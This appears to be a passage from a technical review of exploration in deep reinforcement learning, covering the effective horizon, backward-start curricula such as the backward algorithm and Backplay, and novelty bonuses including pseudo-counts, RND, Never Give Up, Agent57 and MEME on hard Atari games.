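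Ali Taïga and colleagues trained a version of Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. It carries reward back over three decisions at a time instead of one, uses prioritised replay, and predicts how likely different amounts of future reward are, whereas DQN predicts only the average. None of these changes directs the agent towards unfamiliar situations. They trained it with plain ε-greedy exploration, with four versions of a novelty bonus, and with NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and keeps no record of what the agent has visited.

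As expected, Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, while the agents with exploration bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and the best of them reached about 5,000. But Ali Taïga and colleagues found no visible advantage for the bonuses on the other five hard-exploration games in the comparison (Freeway, Gravitar, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture). On Gravitar, ε-greedy exploration beat the other methods by a significant margin.

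They explain that these games were labeled "hard exploration" because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them. Rainbow explores much as DQN does but learns more from what it finds. If Rainbow does much better on a game, random actions must have been leading to useful rewards there, and DQN's difficulty was at least partly with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. Progress that researchers had attributed to better exploration may therefore have come from better learning.

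Equal scores are weaker evidence than this may suggest, because two agents can tie by failing in the same way. All the methods scored well below human level on these five games, so some rewards may have been out of reach with the bonuses as well as with ε-greedy exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned each bonus only on Montezuma's Revenge and left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used alongside their bonus. On Venture, for example, the bonus scored 1,859 with those techniques and a longer training run, while plain PPO scored zero. The benchmark therefore shows that a low score for an undirected agent is not enough to classify a game as hard to explore, but it doesn't show that novelty bonuses are useless on these games.

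The bonus that did best on Montezuma's Revenge lowered the score on every easier game in the benchmark except Seaquest. Two of the other bonuses only matched ε-greedy exploration on the easier games.

### The effective horizon

A better classification would use a property of the game itself to predict whether undirected exploration will work. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed such a property in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead a player would have to search to find the best next action when judging each possibility by playing on at random.

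They define it through a simple procedure. Suppose a game has A possible actions and lasts T steps. At the start of the game, the procedure takes every possible sequence of k actions and plays m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random. It commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then repeats the whole process from the next situation until the game ends. There are Aᵏ sequences to test at each of T steps, and each of the m episodes lasts at most T steps, so the total number of steps is at most

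$$T \times A^k \times m \times T = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

For each k, let mₖ be the smallest number of episodes per sequence with which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon H is the smallest exponent that any choice of k allows:

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Solving the game this way then takes at most T²Aᴴ environment steps. That number grows exponentially with the effective horizon H, which can be much shorter than the game.

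Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions, but the effective horizon is much shorter. Suppose, as before, that random play finds the key about once in 5,000 lives, and that the key is the only goal. With k = 1 and 18 actions, the procedure needs at least about 5,000 episodes per action to reach the reward, which gives an effective horizon of around 1 + log₁₈ 5,000, or 4. If the only reward lay behind a second stretch of the same difficulty, the procedure would need 5,000 times as many episodes, but the effective horizon would grow by only about 3.

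When a reward is merely sparse, m has to grow, because more random episodes will eventually reveal which action is best. More episodes don't solve the problem of deceptive rewards, and can make the procedure more likely to choose the wrong action. If random play on a new screen of Pitfall loses points on average, the procedure will avoid that screen even if it estimates the average exactly. It has to search more actions ahead, which means increasing k, and each additional action multiplies the computation required by A.

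To test the measure, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments from Atari and two other collections of games, Procgen and MiniGrid. They shortened the games enough to tabulate every situation and the result of every action, so they could calculate properties of each game exactly and compare them with how PPO and DQN performed.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that PPO and DQN tended to succeed when the actions with the highest expected return under random play were also the best actions for an optimal player, and tended to fail when they were not. In the successful cases, an agent could start with random play and move toward an optimal policy by learning which actions led to more reward. Earlier theoretical bounds on the amount of play needed did not correlate well with the results. Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the agents' performance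 more closely on all four measures used. These bounds also predicted how performance would change with additional intermediate rewards or a better initial policy.

The procedure works only if repeating the same actions leads to the same situation, which sticky actions prevent. A 2023 follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extends the idea to games with randomness. It replaces the search with SQIRL, an algorithm that collects episodes of random play, fits a model that predicts the return of each action, and improves those predictions with only a few rounds of looking one step further ahead. SQIRL's performance correlated strongly with that of PPO and DQN. Because SQIRL collects data at random and learns from it afterwards, the analysis can treat exploration and learning separately. For the learning part, the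 model only has to predict well on situations similar to those in its data.

The evidence is strongest for the shortened games in the dataset. A player may need only a few rewards to do well in the opening of an Atari game, but finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires saving keys for doors many rooms away. Calculating that level's exact effective horizon would require a table of its situations, which is much harder to produce for a whole level than for a brief opening.

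### Ten difficult games in 2026

Undirected agents had improved considerably by October 2026, when Lintunen and Machado compared their directed agent, Wayfarer, with three undirected ones on the ten games of the challenging set. Two of these, Rainbow and IQN, were value-based. Rainbow explored through noise in its weights. IQN predicts the whole range of possible returns and used ε-greedy exploration. The third, DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and trains its policy on play simulated by that model. It samples actions from its policy and has no novelty bonus.

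Wayfarer learns a small set of numerical features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays. A large change in one of them often means that the agent has moved into a part of the game that is hard to reach from where it was. For a feature u, the agent trains one option to raise its value and another to lower it. The reward for the first option over n steps is

$$r = u(x_{t+n}) - u(x_t)$$

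where xₜ is the observation at step t, and the second option receives the negative of this. With five such features, Wayfarer has ten options, each lasting five steps on average, and it can choose among them as well as the 18 joystick actions. A slowly changing feature might also be something the agent can't affect, such as the traffic in Freeway. Wayfarer therefore also learns to work out from pairs of observations which action it took, which favours features under its control.

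Each agent trained for 200 million frames per game. The scores below come from the last tenth of training and are means over the available runs, five for most agents and four to six for DreamerV3.

| Game | Random | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
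| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall | −229.4 | 6,463.7 | 0.0 | −41.8 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
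| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |

Wayfarer did best on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Its median run on Montezuma's Revenge scored 5,108, above the human reference. Wayfarer played under harder conditions than the value-based agents Rainbow and IQN, whose scores came from an existing collection of results. It faced sticky actions and had to choose among all 18 joystick actions, while Rainbow and IQN had neither constraint and received information about lost lives.

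DreamerV3 did surprisingly well on two games for an agent without directed exploration. It averaged 1,829 points on Montezuma's Revenge with about a tenth of the play used in Burda and colleagues' larger experiments, and more than 26,000 on Private Eye, where plain PPO had scored 105. DreamerV3 can practise on imagined play after a rare success, so it may learn more from each one, although the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. On Venture, however, DreamerV3 and Rainbow scored zero, while IQN averaged 435 with ε-greedy exploration. The games' order of difficulty differs among these undirected agents.

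To find out how much the options contributed, Lintunen and Machado also trained Wayfarer without them, for 100 million frames and three runs per game. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, the median score was 2.51 times as high with options as without them, but the mean was only 1.21 times as high. In another variant, the agent used options only when exploring and did not learn their values. This variant was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. Much of the benefit on those games therefore probably came from the places the options took the agent, while assigning credit to a whole option may have mattered more on the others.

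No agent averaged a positive score on Pitfall, although Wayfarer's options did take it away from the start. By 20 percent of the way through training, one option could cross a deadly puddle, another could jump over holes and climb out when it fell in, and a third travelled underground. The agent moved through the game with some skill but did not learn to collect treasure reliably enough to outweigh the penalties. Lintunen and Machado write that, to their knowledge, no agent learning from a single copy of the game has ever achieved a positive return on it.

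### PPO in Craftax

Undirected exploration can go far when rewards are arranged more favourably, as a recent result outside Atari shows. In Craftax, the player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and fights through the levels of a dungeon. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a PPO agent with memory from scratch for 20 billion steps. The agent reached a return of 162, or 71 percent of the maximum. It learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and reached dungeon level 6.

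Random play would almost never produce that behaviour. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, and it unlocked only 14 of the game's 67 achievements. Some of these, such as making a wooden pickaxe, were easy to find by accident, but the agent placed a stone in only about 1 percent of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4 percent.

Craftax rewards each achievement the first time the player unlocks it in an episode, and many achievements make others possible. Random play can unlock the easiest ones. Once PPO has learned to unlock these reliably, the next ones come within reach. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, the first door came within reach of the self-imitating agent once it had learned to fetch the key.

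Suppose an agent that has mastered one achievement finds the next in 0.4 percent of its episodes. It needs 250 episodes on average to find each new achievement, or 750 to find three, plus the time to learn them. If only the third carried a reward, the agent would not learn to repeat the first two, and it would need 250³, or about 15.6 million, episodes on average to complete the sequence by chance.

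Craftax also runs fast enough on graphics processors to make training for 20 billion steps practical, 400 times the usual number for Atari. Cornelisse still considers it difficult, mainly because an episode can last 100,000 steps and a decision may not bring a benefit until much later. Gathering materials for armour, for instance, exposes the player to monsters, and the armour becomes useful only in the dungeon. PPO could work on these problems because, unlike in Pitfall, it received rewards it could learn from almost immediately.

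## Starting episodes near the reward as a test of the cause

If an agent fails to learn a game with a distant reward only because it rarely reaches it, the same agent should succeed when its training episodes begin close to the reward. If it still fails, there must be another obstacle. Atari games suit this test because the emulator can save and restore the complete state of a game, so an episode can begin at any point a player has already reached.

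### Random starting points from human play

Hosu and Rebedea tried this in 2016 with a method they called human checkpoint replay. They saved 100 states from a person's play in Montezuma's Revenge and 100 in Private Eye, then trained DQN on each game for 50 million frames, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state. They expected at least some of these states to be close enough to a reward for ε-greedy exploration to find it, and that the agent could then learn to reach rewards further away.

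Hosu and Rebedea tested the agents from a separate set of states taken from human play. On Montezuma's Revenge the agent averaged 379.1 points, against 177.1 for a random player, and on Private Eye it averaged 1,264.4 against −41. The Montezuma score isn't comparable with DQN's zero from the normal start, since even random play earns points from the human states in that game. They also did not test a DQN trained from the normal start on the human states, so it is unclear how much the checkpoints helped. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent learned to climb the last ladder to the first key, but it never learned to avoid monsters. Most of the checkpoints in that game had no reward nearby.

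A second experiment put human successes directly into DQN's memory, drawing half of the steps in each update from about 5.5 hours of recorded human play. This agent averaged 218 points on Montezuma's Revenge, only slightly more than random play. It trained for just 15 million frames, so the comparison with the checkpoint agent is uneven, but the result suggests that having examples of success is not enough for an agent to learn from them quickly.

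### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen also started episodes from states that a person had reached, but they chose the states in a particular order. Their backward algorithm works as follows:

1. A person records one demonstration of the game, including the emulator states and the points scored along the way.
2. The algorithm sets a reset point near the end of the demonstration. Many copies of the game run in parallel, and each begins from a state picked at random from a short stretch leading up to that point.
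3. The agent plays on using its own policy, and PPO trains the policy on the game's score.
4. An attempt succeeds if it earns at least as many points as the demonstrator earned from the same state onwards. When at least 20 percent of attempts succeed, the reset point moves a little further back.
5. Training continues until the reset point reaches the beginning of the game.

For example, when the agent is learning the route to the first key, Joe starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump to reach it. Once the agent can do this consistently, Joe starts halfway up the third ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. The last of the five probabilities multiplied earlier is already high when the agent begins to raise the one before it.

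PPO trains only on the agent's own actions, so the agent does not learn by copying the demonstration. Because the agent's network has a memory, the algorithm first feeds it the few demonstration steps that led up to the starting state, but leaves those steps out of the training data.

### The cliff walk

Salimans and Chen first tested the idea on the Blind Cliffwalk, where one wrong action ends the episode. Suppose the agent has already learned the last k − 1 actions and now starts k actions from the end. It picks the one unfamiliar action correctly half the time. On average it fails once, which costs one step, and then succeeds, which takes k steps. Reaching the reward once from every starting point therefore takes

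$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(k+1) = \frac{N(N+3)}{2}$$

steps on average. For 30 states that is 495 steps, compared with about 2.1 billion for a random agent that always starts at the beginning. An agent needs more than one success to learn an action reliably, but even 100 successes from each starting point would take fewer than 50,000 steps.

Salimans and Chen measured how many steps a standard policy-gradient method needed to learn a policy that completes the walk with 95 percent probability, averaging over 20 runs for each condition. Learning time grew exponentially with the length of the walk when episodes began at the usual start, and quadratically when the start moved backwards from near the reward. The policy had separate settings for each state, so the agent could not generalise from one to another. Because the task, reward and learning method were the same in both conditions, the result is good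 evidence that the distance from the start to the reward caused the exponential growth.

Moving the start also makes it easier to assign credit, so the experiment doesn't show that discovery was the only difficulty. When the agent already gets all the later actions right, success depends almost entirely on the one action it has yet to learn, so the reward is a clear signal about that action. Salimans and Chen wrote, when they announced their results, that starting from demonstration states lets them disentangle exploration from learning, but doing so makes both easier at the same time.

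### The result on Montezuma's Revenge

For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points. They were novices at the game and used a tool that let them rewind it and correct their mistakes. They then trained an agent for two weeks with 1,024 copies of the game on 128 graphics processors. The training used about 50 billion frames, 250 times the usual amount for Atari.

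The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes of play, more than any previously published result. Much of its game followed the demonstration, but it collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

The score depends heavily on the game being predictable. Under sticky actions, which were not part of training, the agent averaged about 10,000 points. When it took a random action one percent of the time, it averaged 8,400. It coped better with a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start of the game, and most attempts still matched the demonstrator's score. The agent had therefore learned more than a fixed sequence of button presses. Its average under sticky actions was about four times what plain PPO scored in Burda and colleagues' larger experiments, though far below 74,500.

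Unlike the cliff walk, this experiment changed several things at once. Salimans and Chen did not train the same agent from the usual start for 50 billion frames for comparison. More play alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Ecoffet and colleagues report that undirected agents had scored about 2,500 points or less with as many as 22 billion frames. But Salimans and Chen used a much larger network than usual, which they found necessary to match such a long demonstration. Their algorithm also uses the demonstration for more than starting points, because it stops attempts that fall too far behind the demonstrator's score.

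### The same learning algorithm with different starts

In *Backplay* (2018), Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues independently developed a similar method and tested it with better controls. They compared PPO agents that started episodes at the usual place, at a random point in a demonstration, or at a point that moved backwards through the demonstration on a fixed schedule.

The first task was to find the way through 100 mazes, each 24 squares on a side. From the usual start, the agent learned no useful policy. With random starts, it came within five steps of the shortest route in 91 to 98 percent of the mazes, depending on the quality of the demonstrations. With backward starts, it did so in 94 to 100 percent. Backward starts sped up learning, but random starts were enough to solve the task.

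This was not true of Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up. The agent received a reward of +1 for winning and −1 otherwise, and a game could last 800 steps. Its opponents were three copies of a program that had won a recent competition. Only the agent with backward starts learned to beat them, while the other two learned almost nothing. Adding a small reward for collecting items did not eliminate the difference. After training on 100 maps, the successful agent won 416 out of 1,000 games on ten maps it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised its training games.

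Resnick and colleagues also analysed why the order of the starts matters. In their simplified task, the goal is at most M moves away, and each move brings the agent closer with probability α. They assume that a position matters only through its distance from the goal. Leaving out constant factors, they estimate the amount of play needed as follows:

| Where episodes begin | Play needed | With M = 30 and α = 0.25 |
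|---|---|---|
| Usual start | at least M × α^(−M/2) | 32 billion |
| Random point in the demonstration | M³/α | 108,000 |
| Point moving back one step at a time | M²/α | 3,600 |

Random starts remove the exponential growth, but they waste many attempts on places from which the agent can't yet succeed, and the waste grows with the length of the route. This may be one reason Hosu and Rebedea's checkpoints helped only modestly. Salimans and Chen likewise found that they had to move the start gradually to get any benefit from the demonstration.

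Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, found a similar difference on simulated robot tasks that rewarded only success. They had five demonstrations and moved the agent's starting point backwards through each one separately. After about 241,000 steps, the agent succeeded almost every time when it started from the beginning of a demonstration. When it was trained with starts at random points in the same demonstrations, it had not reached this level after a million steps.

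Backward starts don't require a demonstration. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method for robots that begins near a known goal and uses short random walks to generate more distant starts. When Resnick and colleagues tried it on their mazes, it found a route within five steps of the shortest in only 51 to 77 percent of them. They suggest that random walks can lead into parts of a maze that don't help the agent reach the goal, whereas a demonstration marks out a route to it.

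### Failures that remained

Success from nearby starts shows that an algorithm can learn a behaviour once it is within reach, but not that it will do so reliably. The 74,500 points came from a single trained agent, because training took too many resources to compare several runs systematically. Salimans and Chen acknowledged that results varied substantially and that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed altogether. They also had to tune the entropy bonus carefully, because an agent that acted too randomly made too many mistakes to match the demonstrator over a whole game, while one that acted too predictably stopped learning.

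Ecoffet and colleagues had similar trouble when they used the backward algorithm to train policies from action sequences that their own search had found. Only 40 percent of their attempts succeeded with one demonstration of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, but all five attempts succeeded with ten demonstrations.

Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole demonstration on Gravitar or Pitfall. They suspected that the reduced screen image was part of the problem, because they found the games hard to play from it themselves. Larger networks helped somewhat.

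Ecoffet and colleagues made two further changes for Pitfall. The original algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and +1, which inflated the game's small penalties and made learning nearly impossible, so they scaled the rewards instead. The rule for stopping slow attempts could also end an attempt over a small penalty that the demonstrator had taken too, so they allowed the agent to fall 250 points behind.

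Even with these changes, the algorithm failed on full-length demonstrations of Pitfall, though it succeeded on versions cut to about half the length. Ecoffet and colleagues think this may be because some rooms look almost identical but require the player to go in different directions. An agent that starts mid-game hasn't seen the earlier rooms, so it has little chance to learn to use them to work out where it is. Moving the start can therefore create a new difficulty while removing the original one.

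Ecoffet and colleagues later overcame these failures in *First return, then explore*, using a modified backward algorithm with ten demonstrations per game and automatic reward scaling. Under sticky actions, it averaged 7,588 points on Gravitar and 6,954 on Pitfall, both above the human reference scores. They also applied it to the robot arm task in which PPO had found no reward in a billion frames. After training from successful demonstrations, the arm put the object on the correct shelf in 99 percent of trials.

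The choice of learning algorithm still matters. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) trained simulated robots on 14 tasks with a reward only for success and a single demonstration of each task. Their agent succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time within an hour of training, and did almost as well when it was given only the demonstration's states and not its actions. But when they replaced its learning algorithm, which reuses stored experience, with PPO and kept the same kind of starts, training failed completely. PPO had learned from backward starts in Pommerman and Montezuma's Revenge, but on these tasks starting near the reward was not enough for it to learn.

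Where episodes start also affects which behaviour the agent learns. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstrator takes a poor route and misses a shortcut near the beginning. They expect an agent with backward starts to do worse there than one that always begins at the usual place, because it spends most of its early training along the poor route and is less likely to find the shortcut. Backward starts make it easier to find the demonstrated behaviour and variations on it, such as collecting a few more diamonds, but a better strategy or an exploit far from the demonstration can remain just as hard to find.

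## Rewards for novelty

Starting an agent near the reward works only if someone already knows where the reward is. A novelty bonus doesn't require that knowledge. It adds a second reward to the game's own, so that at each step the agent learns from

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

where e is the reward from the game, i is the bonus, which is large in unfamiliar situations and small in familiar ones, and β is the weight of the bonus.

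Suppose an agent plays Montezuma's Revenge twice and scores zero both times, but in the second game Joe reaches the rope for the first time. A policy-gradient agent trained on score alone learns nothing from either game. With the novelty bonus, the second game gets a higher reward, so training makes the actions that led to the rope more likely. Once Joe reaches the rope often, its bonus shrinks, and reaching the platform beyond it brings more reward. The agent therefore receives small rewards on the way to the key, as PPO did on the way to the harder achievements in Craftax, but here the training method produces them without using any information about where the key is.

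### Counting screens that rarely repeat

In a small environment, an algorithm can count the agent's visits N(x) to each situation x and add a bonus proportional to 1/√N(x) to the reward. This fails on Atari because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that also counts visits to similar screens.

They start from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen and adjusts these probabilities after each screen it observes. Let ρ be the probability of screen x just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen just after. If the model were only counting, ρ would be the number of visits to x divided by the total number of observations, and one more visit would add 1 to both. Bellemare and colleagues therefore look for a pseudo-count N̂ and a total n̂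 that satisfy

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

and the bonus is

$$\beta\,(\hat N + 0.01)^{-1/2}$$

with β = 0.05 in their DQN experiments. As an example, take a screen whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0201 when the agent sees it. Its pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.9799 / 0.0001, or about 196, and its bonus is 0.0036. If the probability of another screen rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, its pseudo-count is about 0.1 and its bonus is 0.15, which is 42 times as large. A completely new screen, with a pseudo-count of zero, earns 0.5. That is half the value of the first key for an agent that counts every gain as 1.

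The probabilities of real screens are far smaller than these, because the model shrinks each screen to 42 by 42 pixels, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and multiplies the pixel probabilities together. When probabilities are this small, the pseudo-count depends only on their relative increase. It is 1 if seeing a screen doubles the screen's probability, and 100 if seeing it raises the probability by 1 percent.

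Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway by having the chicken alternate between waiting and walking up the screen. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings. It was only a fraction of the true number, but a bonus mainly has to rank situations by familiarity.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for the same agent without it. With the bonus, the average score was 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, by which time one of the five runs was consistently scoring 6,600. The agent's performance also depended on how it learned. When Bellemare and colleagues stopped using the full return of each episode in the training targets, the agent with the bonus still explored more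 than the agent without it, but its performance soon collapsed.

The same kind of bonus was less effective with A3C. Under sticky actions, the agent averaged 1,127 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, but only 142.5 when losing a life ended the training episode. On Pitfall, the bonus lowered A3C's average from −9 to −156, probably because an agent that moves around more runs into more hazards.

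### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues measure familiarity without estimating probabilities. Their method, Random Network Distillation or RND, works as follows:

1. A target network with random weights turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). Its weights never change.
2. A second network, the predictor, sees the same screen and produces its own list f̂(x). Training on the screens the agent visits brings the predictor's output closer to the target's.
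3. The bonus for reaching a screen is the error that remains:

$$i = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

4. The method divides this bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of bonuses varies, so that its size stays similar across games and throughout training.
5. PPO trains the policy on the game's reward and the bonus together.

The numbers in f(x) have no useful meaning. The predictor's error can still measure novelty because the predictor matches those numbers well only on screens similar to those it has trained on. However, a powerful enough predictor could in principle copy the target network exactly, and the bonus would then be zero even on new screens. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was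 high when it had seen few examples and fell as it saw more, as a measure of novelty should.

PPO predicts future reward to estimate advantages. Burda and colleagues gave the network two outputs, called value heads, one for the game's reward and one for the bonus. This lets them discount the game's reward by a factor of 0.999 per step and the bonus by 0.99. The sum of future game rewards stops at game over, but the sum of future bonuses continues into the next game, because an agent whose future bonuses ended at game over would be too cautious. They compare this to a person attempting a risky jump towards what may be a secret room. If the jump fails, the player can try again and loses only the time it takes to replay the game up to that point.

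Counting the score from later games in the same way would create a loophole, since the agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. OpenAI, where Burda worked, describes a bug that did this in its announcement of RND. The developers noticed the bug only because the predicted future score rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents found more rooms when future bonuses still counted after game over, up to 21 in one run, and in four of five such runs the best game scored 6,700 points. With the game's reward added, counting bonuses past game over still led to more rooms, but the average score was similar. Using two value heads instead of one did not help by itself.

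In the earlier comparison with plain PPO, RND beat the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Gravitar, but scored far below it on Private Eye and Solaris and averaged −3 on Pitfall. Training on 1,024 copies of Montezuma's Revenge for 16 billion frames raised RND's average on that game from 8,152 points to 10,070, and each run found 20 to 22 rooms. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level, with a best score of 17,500.

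The agent rarely passed the level because it had to save two keys for the end, giving up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for carrying unused keys was too small to make up for this loss. In their view, RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not choices whose consequences come much later.

### Never Give Up, Agent57 and MEME

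With bonuses like these, a place that has become familiar pays almost nothing, even if the agent has to cross it to reach something new. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, added a second kind of novelty that starts afresh in every episode. Their agent keeps a memory of the situations it has visited in the current episode and compares each new one with its ten nearest neighbours there. The episodic bonus is approximately

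$$i_{\text{episode}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} K\big(f(x), f_j\big)}}$$

where f(x) describes the current situation, the fⱼ describe the neighbours, and K is close to 1 for nearly identical situations and close to 0 for very different ones. The sum therefore works like a count of visits within the episode. RND's error then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, so that places that are new across the whole of training pay more. When that factor has fallen to 1, the agent still has a reason to cover as much ground as it can in each game.

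The network that produces the description f(x) learns, as Wayfarer does, to identify which action the agent took between two screens, so f(x) tends to leave out background changes.

Because the episodic bonus never disappears, a single policy would always be partly pursuing novelty instead of points. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, weighting the bonus by values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 pursues only points and is the one evaluated. The others explore and help to train the shared network.

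The agent builds on R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory, and learned from 256 copies of each game for a total of 35 billion frames. Games began with up to 30 idle actions, without sticky actions. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained several variants for the same number of frames, with three runs each:

| Game | R2D2, no bonus | R2D2 with RND | Episodic bonus only, one policy | Never Give Up, 32 policies | Human reference |
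|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 13,300 | 15,600 | 12,400 | 14,100 | 3,400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 10,400 | 4,800 |
| Pitfall | −3.5 | −0.5 | 15,200 | 8,400 | 6,500 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 40,600 | 100,000 | 69,600 |
| Solaris | 6,000 | 4,300 | 5,700 | 4,900 | 12,300 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 46 | 1,700 | 1,200 |

Of the two kinds of novelty, RND mattered more on Montezuma's Revenge and memory within the episode mattered more on Pitfall. Never Give Up was the first agent to score above zero on Pitfall without demonstrations, hand-made features or changes to the state of the game. It visited an average of 46 screens per episode and crossed 14 before reaching the first treasure. A bonus that fades too early had not been enough because of this long stretch without reward.

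But the result was fragile. The score of 15,200 points had an uncertainty of 9,400, and versions with two or eight policies averaged slightly below zero. In the same table, R2D2 beat the human reference on Gravitar and Venture without any bonus, which confirms how far undirected exploration can go with enough play.

In another experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues addressed the problem of saving keys. They gave the agent hand-made features read from the game's memory, including the number of keys held, and cleared the episodic memory only after every third game. Repeating the first game's choices then earned a smaller bonus in the second and third, and the agent learned to use a different combination of keys and doors in each game. It averaged 14,660 points in the first game and 34,040 in the third, where it consistently reached the second level. The agent did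 not vary its choices this way when it used features it had learned itself.

Never Give Up plays each of its policies equally often, however useful each is for the game. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a controller that chooses a policy at the start of each episode based on the policies' recent scores. It also used separate networks to predict the game's reward and the bonus, and allowed discount factors of up to 0.9999. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to exceed the human reference on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It did so on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. These results use the best average reached at any point in training, which is more generous than using the average at the end.

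*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that keeps Agent57's approach to exploration but learns more efficiently. MEME trains each policy on the experience collected by all of them, and it passes reward back to earlier decisions faster. It exceeded the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, and the paper reports similar results with sticky actions. Agent57 had therefore needed most of its 78 billion frames because it learned slowly. Even so, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were among the last games on which either agent passed the human reference. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that an agent may need very many episodes in these games before it produces any experience worth learning from.

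### Bonuses that fade or change too quickly

Suppose an agent has crossed a room so often that the room's pseudo-count is 10,000. With β at 0.05, the bonus for each visit is now 0.0005. A difficult jump leads from the room to an unseen area with a bonus of 0.5, but the agent has never made the jump, so it has not learned to expect that reward. It can still make the jump by chance, but the bonus no longer draws it to the edge to try, so its exploration is undirected again. Ecoffet and colleagues call a related failure detachment, in which an agent loses track of promising areas it has already reached. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the bonus as one of two serious drawbacks of RND. The other is that RND depends on how the random network is set up.

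It is hard to choose how fast the bonus should fall as N̂ grows. Bellemare and colleagues compared bonuses proportional to 1/√N̂ and 1/N̂ in A3C, and the 1/√N̂ bonus did better over 200 million frames. They suspect that the 1/N̂ bonus fell too abruptly.

The bonus for reaching a place can fade before the agent has learned to seek it. Bellemare and colleagues point out that this can happen because DQN learns much more slowly than their density model. Burda and colleagues dealt with this problem when they increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128. They trained the predictor on only a quarter of the screens, so the bonus faded no faster than before while the policy had four times as much data per update. With these larger batches, the policy scored higher after a similar number of updates.

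*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another weakness of RND, its inconsistent bonus. The paper's method draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution and uses their statistics to calculate a more consistent bonus.

### The noisy-television problem

Many bonuses reward an agent for reaching a screen it failed to predict. This relies on prediction errors coming from inexperience and shrinking with practice. If the outcome is random, practice doesn't help, and the agent can collect the bonus forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it. OpenAI built a version of this by placing an agent in a simulated maze with a television that switched channels at random.

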